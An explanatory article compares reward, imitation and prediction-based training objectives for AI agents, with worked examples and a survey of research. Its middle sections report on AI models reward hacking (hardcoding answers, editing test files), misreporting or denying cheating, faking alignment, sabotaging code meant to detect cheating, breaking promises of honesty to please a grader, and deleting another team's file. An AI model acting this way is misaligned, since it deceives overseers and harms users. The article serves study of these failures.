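# Learning without a reward function: training agents on their own predictions, compared with imitation and task reward

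## What signals can an agent be trained on?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that interacts with an environment. The environment may be a video game, a building that a robot moves through, or the websites that a language model browses. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as an image or the text of a page, and picks an action, such as a joystick move or a click. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network that turns the latest observation, often together with a memory of earlier ones, into a probability for each available action.

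An untrained network acts more or less at random. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, in many small steps that raise or lower a measured quantity, the training objective. Designers write this objective, or gather the data from which a computer calculates it, rather than writing the behaviour itself. The agent learns whichever behaviour does well on the objective and training happens to find. Goal specification, the means by which designers settle which outcomes an agent will pursue, therefore depends largely on the source of the training signal. The signal can come from a score for doing a task, a record of how people or experts behaved, or the agent's own predictions about what it will see.

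### Three formulas

A task reward is a number from outside the agent that scores how well it did what its designers wanted: points in a game, say, or 1 for a delivered parcel and 0 otherwise. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard objective as the expected sum of such rewards. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

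$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(o_t, a_t)\right]$$

$R$ is the reward function, which the designers supply. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the runs the policy might produce, since both the policy's choices and the environment's responses can be random. Many versions also shrink later rewards by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so quicker routes score slightly better. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for such a policy, mostly by trial and error.

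Often nobody can supply $R$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, give the example of a language model filling in a web form: the form may appear to go through, with no sign of whether each field was right. The usual way round this is imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce the actions found in recorded behaviour of people or experts. Take $N$ recorded pairs, each made up of an observation $o_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took. Training adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to maximise

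$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, so computing it requires no reward. The term equals 0 when the policy was certain of that action and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training penalizes confident disagreement with the expert most.

Prediction of observations needs neither a reward nor an expert. A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what it will observe after an action. Once an agent has one, it can run the model forward and try out courses of action in simulation, a use that *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes. The world model learns by maximising

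$$\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

which is the log-probability it gave to each observation that actually came next. Surprise is the same quantity for a single observation with the sign reversed. If the logarithm has base 2, the unit is the bit: an observation to which the agent gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, one with a probability of a quarter carries 2 bits, and one it was certain of carries none.

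The formulas for imitation and prediction have the same form and differ only in what is predicted. An agent chooses its actions, so learning to predict an expert's actions already gives it a way to behave. Observations come from the environment, so learning to predict them gives the agent knowledge without determining what it will do with that knowledge.

### Four choices that are easy to run together

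Descriptions such as "the agent learns from its own predictions" fit systems that have little in common, because they leave several design choices unstated.

An agent can be trained on prediction error as a loss to reduce, a reward to increase, or both. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, reviews his own early design, which uses it as both. One network, the world model, learns to predict the effects of actions by reducing its error. Another network, the controller, picks the actions and receives that same error as its reward, which drives it towards situations that the world model still predicts badly. Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, use the same arrangement with larger networks. Their world model predicts a compressed encoding of future observations. The policy's reward for reaching an observation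 is the world model's loss on it, divided by a running estimate of how much such losses vary. Zhang and colleagues use prediction error only as a loss. Their language model learns to predict the page that follows an action, but its predictions don't affect any reward. Learning to predict can change its behaviour only through the weights that prediction and action share.

If prediction error feeds into the policy's reward, the designer has to choose whether to reward or penalize it. Curiosity methods reward the agent for surprise. *SMIRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards it for the log-probability of the state it reaches, so familiar situations score higher. The paper calls this the opposite of earlier work on novelty-seeking, but the two rewards also measure different things. The simplest curiosity reward in *Reinforcement Learning* measures how badly the agent predicted the result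 of an action, while the model in *SMIRL* ignores the action and estimates how common each state has been during the current episode. An entirely predictable trip to an unfamiliar room would therefore earn a curious agent nothing, but would lower a surprise-avoiding agent's reward. A third option, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 for environments that contain pure noise, is to reward the fall in prediction error rather than its level.

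Imitation needs records of someone worth copying, though not necessarily a human. Zhang and colleagues point out that stronger language models now generate some of the demonstrations on which agents train. A world model can learn from anyone's records, including those used for imitation. Zhang and colleagues' procedure starts from expert records and adds to them. At each recorded observation, the initial policy proposes several alternatives to the expert's action, the system carries them out, and the resulting pages, including error messages, become targets for prediction. The data made this way can be up to ten times as large as the expert data, and it covers mistakes that experts rarely make. A model that had only watched experts book flights, for example, would have seen few invalid dates and would have little basis for predicting what follows one. In ordinary text, the distinction between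 observation and action is less clear, because the next word is an observation when a language model learns from a human document and an action when the model writes.

The remaining choice, which probably has the widest consequences, is what to compare the agent's output with. A world-checked signal compares a prediction with what the agent then observes, while a self-checked signal compares a model's output only with the model's own other outputs or probabilities. Majority voting is a simple case of self-checking. Suppose a language model answers the same mathematics question ten times, giving 12 on seven occasions and 15 on three. Training then gives a reward of 1 to each answer of 12 and 0 to each answer of 15, even if the correct answer is 15.

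Other self-checked signals measure how confident the model was while writing. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) shows that four of these follow one pattern, an average of confidence over the whole answer:

$$\text{reward} = f\left(\frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_T}{T}\right)$$

Here $T$ is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $c_t$ is the model's confidence at position $t$. Some methods calculate confidence from the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and others from the probability of the token it produced. The function $f$ only rescales the average. Everything in the calculation except the question comes from the model.

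The two kinds of signal can look alike as formulas. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) lists the confidence rewards in use, including the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. Berseth and colleagues also reward log-probability, but their agent estimates the probability of a state that the environment supplied. The language model writes the tokens itself, so it can raise its reward by writing whatever it already assigns the highest probability, and no outside event will show that it is wrong.

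A world-checked signal is not necessarily trustworthy. An agent's actions affect what it sees, and arranging for convenient observations may be easier than understanding the environment better. The check can also be indirect. In Guo and colleagues' system, the world model compares its prediction with an encoding of the later observation, produced by a slowly updated copy of the agent's own encoder. The signal is still world-checked because it depends on a real observation, but the agent learned the features that represent that observation.

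### Two uses of "intrinsic"

An intrinsic objective is a training signal computed from the agent's own predictions or observations, without a score for any task. This definition includes both world-checked and self-checked signals. The research literature rarely uses "intrinsic" so broadly, and its branches use the word with two different meanings.

Research on curiosity uses "intrinsic" for signals that depend on what the environment does. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* adopts a definition under which an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of what they mean. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) studies three such objectives, all calculated from a record of what the agent saw. Input entropy measures how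 varied the agent's observations are, information gain measures how much it has learned about how its environment works, and empowerment measures how much its actions influence what it sees next.

Recent papers on language models reserve the word "intrinsic" for signals that need no outside observation. He and colleagues define intrinsic rewards as those "generated solely by the model itself", which include confidence and majority votes. *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) also uses the term this way, for example to describe the distance between a model's next-token probabilities and a uniform distribution. This usage conflicts most clearly with that of curiosity research when a model is rewarded for correctly predicting the next word of a real document. The reward compares a prediction with an observation, so a curiosity researcher could reasonably call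 it intrinsic, but He and colleagues class it as external. They also class rewards from compilers and proof checkers as external. Those are better thought of as task rewards that need no human marker, because they score whether the model solved a problem.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) objects to how language-model research uses the word "curiosity". One of its examples is CoVo, a training method whose reward combines the consistency of a model's reasoning paths with a curiosity bonus. The bonus is a function of perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own text. The paper argues that the prediction has the wrong target, because an agent can be uncertain about its own outputs for reasons unrelated to what it knows about the world. It accepts that such bonuses are useful because they broaden the search for answers.

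Schmidhuber, a founder of the older tradition, co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a defence of that tradition, but the technical distinction holds regardless. The paper's standard for curiosity is stricter than world-checking. A curious agent must also improve its predictions during the episode, choose actions for the improvement it expects from them, and keep what it learned after the original observations have dropped out of its context window (the text the model can take into account at one time). An agent that learned from world-checked signals last month and now runs with fixed weights would not automatically qualify.

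### A house with four places

A small invented example lets us compare the different objectives in the same setting. An agent lives in a house with four places. At each step it chooses one to visit and sees one view there. It knows from the start how likely each view is, and the only fact it lacks is which picture lies on the workbench.

| Place | What the agent sees | Surprise | Task reward per visit | Share of recorded human visits |
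|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | The same view every time | 0 bits | 0 | 0% |
| Screen | One of eight equally likely pictures, drawn afresh on every visit | 3 bits on every visit | 0 | 10% |
| Workbench | One of eight pictures, fixed but unknown at first | 3 bits on the first visit, then 0 | 0 | 20% |
| Kitchen | One of two equally likely views, drawn afresh on every visit | 1 bit on every visit | 1 | 70% |

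By the definition of surprise, any one of eight equally likely pictures gives $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits, and either of the two kitchen views, with a probability of 1/2 each, gives 1 bit. The screen and the workbench are equally surprising on a first visit and differ only when the agent returns. By then the agent knows the workbench picture and gives it a probability of 1, while the screen shows a new picture that the old one did not help predict. *Reinforcement Learning* calls the agent's uncertainty about the workbench epistemic, because learning can remove it, and its uncertainty about the screen aleatoric, because learning cannot.

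The task takes place in the kitchen, and every visit there earns a reward of 1. The last column comes from recordings of people who used the house before the agent arrived. The recordings show which places they chose, but not their reasons or any rewards.

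## What does a task reward specify, and how do agents get round it?

In the house example, only the kitchen pays. An agent trained on that reward will end up going to the kitchen almost every time, whatever earlier occupants did there. The usual way to train it is a policy gradient, which adjusts the weights after each action according to how well things went:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

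$G$ is the return, the total reward the agent collected from that action onwards. The baseline $b$ is roughly what it would normally have collected, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last factor is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. The update therefore makes the action more likely if the return is above the baseline and less likely if it is below. Imitation learning uses the same last factor, but applies it to the expert's actions and always makes them more likely.

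Suppose each run is a single visit and the policy stores one number per place, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The numbers start out equal, so the agent picks each place with probability 0.25 and earns 0.25 on average, which serves as the baseline. With a step size of 1, one visit to the kitchen raises its probability to 0.41. From the same starting point, one visit to the cupboard would lower the cupboard's probability to 0.21. If the agent's initial policy never chose the kitchen, every return and the baseline would be 0, and the agent would learn nothing.

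For language models, developers often compute the baseline from several attempts at the same prompt, a method known as GRPO. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), for example, draws 16 answers to each prompt. If 4 of the 16 earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the baseline is the average, 0.25, so training makes the successful answers more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the baseline, so there is no difference to learn from.

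A single number also carries little information about which actions earned it. *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"* (Yang, 2026) used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train agents on Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent has to land a small craft on a pad. The agents needed about 520,000 steps to reach a 90% success rate in still air. With wind, they averaged 81% after a million steps.

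### Where the score comes from

The oldest source of task reward is a function designers write by hand. For Lunar Lander, they typically subtract points for each engine firing and add points for approaching the pad and touching down on both legs. They have to decide how many points each is worth, and so how much fuel is worth using for a gentler landing.

Nobody can write such a function for a helpful answer or a clear summary. Developers instead ask people to compare pairs of outputs and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives outputs $A$ and $B$ the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, a common formula for the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

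$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so a lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. The policy then trains on $r$ as its reward. It is being pushed towards what a network predicts people would approve of, and the network may predict badly for outputs unlike those that people compared. A general-purpose model can also do the judging. In Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent that plays three-dimensional video games, one Gemini model proposes tasks and another scores the agent's attempts.

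The remaining common source of reward is an automatic check, such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and compares the result with the expected one. Such checks take little enough compute to mark millions of attempts, and they don't depend on anyone's taste, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

All three let designers name an outcome without knowing how to reach it. A unit test doesn't restrict how a program works, so an agent can pass it with a method that no programmer demonstrated. *SIMA 2* started mostly from recordings of human play, then learned new skills in unfamiliar game worlds without a person setting the tasks or marking the results. The same freedom lets agents use methods that the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of them.

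### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

If the house's designers detect kitchen visits with software that recognises the kitchen in the agent's camera image, and the unknown picture on the workbench is a photograph of the kitchen, the agent also receives a reward of 1 for each visit to the workbench. It then has no reason to prefer the real kitchen, and if the workbench is closer, a discount factor makes visiting the photograph more valuable.

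Reward hacking occurs when an agent raises the measured training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. Programming tasks offer many ways to do this. In *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark built from competition-style coding problems, agents can write the expected answers directly into their programs or edit the test file. The shortcuts in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) include skipping verification steps, working out answers from nearby metadata and tampering with the evaluation functions. Models can also game rewards computed from their own confidence, which doesn't require editing any files.

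Reward hacking can also be hard to notice in the final result. Yang trained agents to fly through gaps in a row of barriers, scoring each action by how much closer it brought the craft's vertical speed to a recommended value. When Yang updated each action only on its own score, the agents passed well inside the gaps, with an average clearance of 0.166 out of a maximum of 0.2. Yang then used PPO to maximise the sum of the same scores over time. Those agents had a clearance of only 0.053 and fired their thrusters in 115 of the 116 steps, probably because the scores reward corrections and a craft that stays off-centre has more corrections to make. They still got through all the barriers in 99% of runs, so counting only successful flights would have shown almost nothing wrong.

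### Policies that learn something other than the reward

A reward can measure exactly the right thing and still not determine what the policy learns. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Seeking the coin and running right both earned the reward during training, so the two could be told apart only when the coin was somewhere else.

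More generally, training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Suppose an update multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor $w$, which averages 1, and let $z$ be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The change in the trait's overall frequency is then

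$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Suppose half of a model's answers pass a test, and the model looked at the test file first in 60% of the passing answers and 20% of the failing ones, or 40% overall. If an update raises the share of passing answers to 60% and treats all passing answers alike, the share in which the model looked at the test file rises to 44%, even though this behavior wasn't specified in the reward and may not have helped the model pass. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrates the effect in a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward function stayed the same, while the correlation between an unrewarded trait and the quality of an action varied. Traits spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

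A model that learns to cheat on its tasks can also pick up more serious traits. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat and trained it on coding environments from the company's production training that could be cheated in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to pretend to be aligned, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals, none of which the training had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

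One of their remedies was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. That misbehaviour therefore seems to have come more from what the model learned about how to behave when it cheated against instructions than from the cheating itself. The remedy is only partial, as Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which such prompts still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

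A model might also learn to care about the grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking if it represents the grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. This differs from reward hacking, because an agent can find a loophole by chance without any notion of a grader, and a reward-seeker will do honest work if the grader is accurate.

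That makes reward-seeking hard to observe, because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code, and the difference in style showed whose preference they followed. The documents gave the grader and users opposing preferences because, in early trials, a model that read about only one party's preference often assumed that the others shared it. They kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

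To check the method, they first applied it to models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party in all three cases. They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided increasingly with the grader. When the documents described conflicts between other parties, the results changed comparatively little.

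In one experiment, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described the grader as rewarding either task completion or honesty, and OpenAI's leadership as preferring the other.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
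| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% is not evidence that the documents made it less honest. The 9% is more striking, because the model became honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that its developers preferred task completion.

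It is unclear how general this is. The strength of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations, and the versions tested were not the ones that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), posted on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, reported that the effect did not replicate when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on automatic checks. Training on such checks therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least at the scale of Olmo's training. In the original study, explicitly training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

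The usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong rule is more varied training. An agent that has learned to run right, for example, will fail when the coin appears on the left, and so learn a better rule. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this works on a reward-seeker, which can adapt to each new environment by working out what its grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, goes further. It sets out a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

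Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 10,000 updates are spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one of them can be reinforced by at most 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, the maximum falls to 10. In either case, all 10,000 updates can reinforce a habit of finding out what the grader checks, or a habit of working out what the user wants and doing it. Variety removes narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine which of these two habits the agent learns. That probably depends on how often the graders reward something the user would not have wanted.

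### Do better checks and training solve the problem?

Developers can reply that cheating is a fault in particular graders and training runs, and that they are getting better at fixing it. The best evidence for this is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary agent tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The tests don't train the agents, so the results measure habits the agents already have.

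| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The rates vary too much for frequent cheating to be an unavoidable result of training on rewards. Some developers have also reduced cheating quickly. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A few months later, OpenAI's models had the two lowest rates in the table. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, although the interval for Opus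 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%.

The table cannot show what caused the improvement, because the models differ in many ways. The known methods also seem to work better on some models than on others. Gray Swan's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen appeared six days apart, and Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often. Samyani and Jozdien tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour more broadly. They succeeded with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because the training data was not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

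Better checks also have a mixed record. Lynch and Rosenfeld found that hidden extra tests did little to improve the detection of cheating, while a language model acting as judge worked very well in clear cases. But catching a cheat may not be enough to stop it spreading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% did if an AI reviewer had rejected it.

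Rates also depend heavily on the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The 0.8% rate in Gray Swan's scenarios is encouraging for similar tasks, but it may not carry over to harder ones with more tempting shortcuts.

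A reward-seeker would also cheat rarely if it believed that graders punish cheating. An evaluator who saw the late version of o3 only when the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty would have had little reason to suspect how it behaved when it believed the opposite.

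## What does imitating real data specify, and where does it fail?

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, applies the imitation formula from the first section to a fixed set of recordings. The agent doesn't act during training, so the recordings have to show all the behaviour the designers want it to learn.

In the house, nothing the agent sees beforehand distinguishes one visit from another, so its policy is four fixed probabilities. The probabilities that best fit the recordings are the recorded shares: 70% for the kitchen, 20% for the workbench, 10% for the screen and none for the cupboard. Suppose the agent chose the kitchen 90% of the time and the workbench and screen 5% each. It would earn 0.9 per visit instead of 0.7, but its average surprise at the recorded choices would be 1.40 bits instead of 1.16, so training would push it back towards fewer kitchen visits.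 The trained agent therefore makes 30% of its visits to the workbench and screen, which the designers consider wasted, whatever reasons the people in the recordings had for going there.

Imitation has the advantage of conveying aims that nobody wrote down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. A designer writing a reward would have to decide how bad a dropped cup is compared with a cracked one, while a person's grip already reflects that trade-off. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, extends the point to manners, since children learn how to apologise and what counts as rude, often without any explicit reward. Cloning also gives an agent little reason to invent shortcuts. If no programmer in the recordings edited a test file, a cloned agent probably won't either, though it will copy the programmers'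 bugs.

Recordings can also contain several good methods whose average fails. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that outputs the average steering angle will hit it. The policy has to represent both options and pick one.

### Small mistakes lead to unfamiliar situations

A cloned policy learns from situations that the expert reached, but has to act in situations that it reaches itself. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, every mistake takes it somewhere the recordings don't cover, and it never finds its way back. If each step from the mistake onwards costs 1, a mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step run costs $T - t + 1$. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected cost is at most

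$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With a mistake rate of 0.1%, the exact expected loss is 4.9 for a run of 100 steps and 18.8 for 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. An agent that recovered immediately from each mistake would have an expected loss of only 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved the general result that a cloned policy's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. The usual remedy is DAgger, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tested on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros. The learner acts, the expert labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss is then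 roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra loss grows in proportion to $T$. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. DAgger also needs an expert who stays available. Early experience, covered in a later section, instead lets the agent learn from the results of its own actions.

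The quadratic bound gave cloning a worse reputation than it deserved. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, considered an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Until their first disagreement, the expert and the clone follow the same path, so the probability that they disagree somewhere is the same whichever of them is acting. If no run can earn more than $R$ in total, the clone loses at most $R$ times that probability. The older argument estimates this probability by adding up the errors at every step, which brings in a factor of $T$. But cloning with the logarithmic formula fits the probability of the whole run. With $n$ recorded runs and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, one of which matches the expert, the loss is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

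$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

This expression does not include $T$. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$, and the loss grows linearly with the length of the run rather than quadratically. The improvement depends on using the same weights at every step, as most current systems do. For experts who vary their behaviour, the number of recordings needed can still grow with $T^2$ in the worst case. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

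Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, asking the expert for corrections offers no general advantage. In practice, corrections often help a lot, and later work suggests this is because the conditions don't always hold. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) attributes the benefit to experts that the learner's network cannot represent. With such experts, corrections help even in single-step tasks, where errors cannot compound.

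*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers imitation of experts who make mistakes. If 5% of an expert's actions are errors, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain none. A learner trained only on demonstrations needs exponentially more of them as the task gets longer to match what the expert would have achieved without errors. A learner that can query the same expert about situations it has reached itself needs a number of rounds that grows only polynomially. Querying the expert also worked better in experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, where the expert was another language model with added noise.

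Imitation has a further problem in robots, where steering angles and joint forces vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the run, even when the expert and the physical system are both stable. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding the actions to a fixed list introduces its own error, which more data can't remove. The remedies in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) are to have the policy choose several actions at a time and carry them all out, and to collect demonstrations that depart from the expert's usual path.

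### Asking for success

Designers who dislike the 70/20/10 split can label each recorded visit with its result, train the model on the visits and their labels, and then have it predict what people did on successful visits. This works perfectly in the house because every rewarded visit was to the kitchen.

Imitating real data can fail when success takes several good moves in a row. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and starting with a diamond but playing a heart later always loses.

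Suppose the recordings come from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Two thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so an agent that copies the winners starts with a heart two thirds of the time. After a first diamond, this agent would play two more and win every time. But its first choice reflects how often random players lost after a diamond, as if a weaker player were going to take over, so it wins only two thirds of its games.

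Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence and define it by comparing a policy $\pi$ with what the same policy does in the runs where it succeeds:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\pi(a \mid s, \text{success}) \,\|\, \pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

The sum covers every situation $s$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. Incoherence is therefore zero when knowing that a run will succeed doesn't change the prediction of what the agent will do.

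The remedy is to let the agent play, keep the games it wins and retrain on those. In the card game, this doubles the odds of starting with a diamond each time:

| Policy | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Copies the winners among the random players | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 9/10 |

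The later data record what happens after a diamond when this agent is playing. Douglas and colleagues proved that in finite games the process converges to an optimal policy and the incoherence goes to zero, as long as the initial policy gives every action some probability.

The results of the noughts and crosses experiment were less tidy. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games and asked for wins scored an average of 0.71 when it moved first against a random opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised this to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0 and then rose to 4.6. The rise doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only in the limit. Even in the card game, the divergence at the first choice rises slightly before it falls.

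The remedy also introduces a task reward. Someone or something has to determine which games the agent won, and that amounts to a reward of 1 or 0. Designers who turned to imitation because they had no such reward can't use this remedy.

### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Experts often know things that the recordings don't show. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, use an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The recorded expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The agent doesn't know, and starts by giving each box a probability of 1/2. If it watches the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule gives

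$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{expert opens 1}) = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

Now suppose the agent has to act. It expects the expert to open either box with equal probability, picks one at random and gets box 1. This choice was equally likely wherever the prize was, so

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{open 1})) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \tfrac12$$

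The notation "do" marks an action that the agent chose rather than observed. A model trained only on recordings has seen "box 1 opened" followed by a prize every time, so it uses the first calculation for both chosen and observed actions. When it opens box 1 itself, it predicts the prize with certainty but gets the frog half the time.

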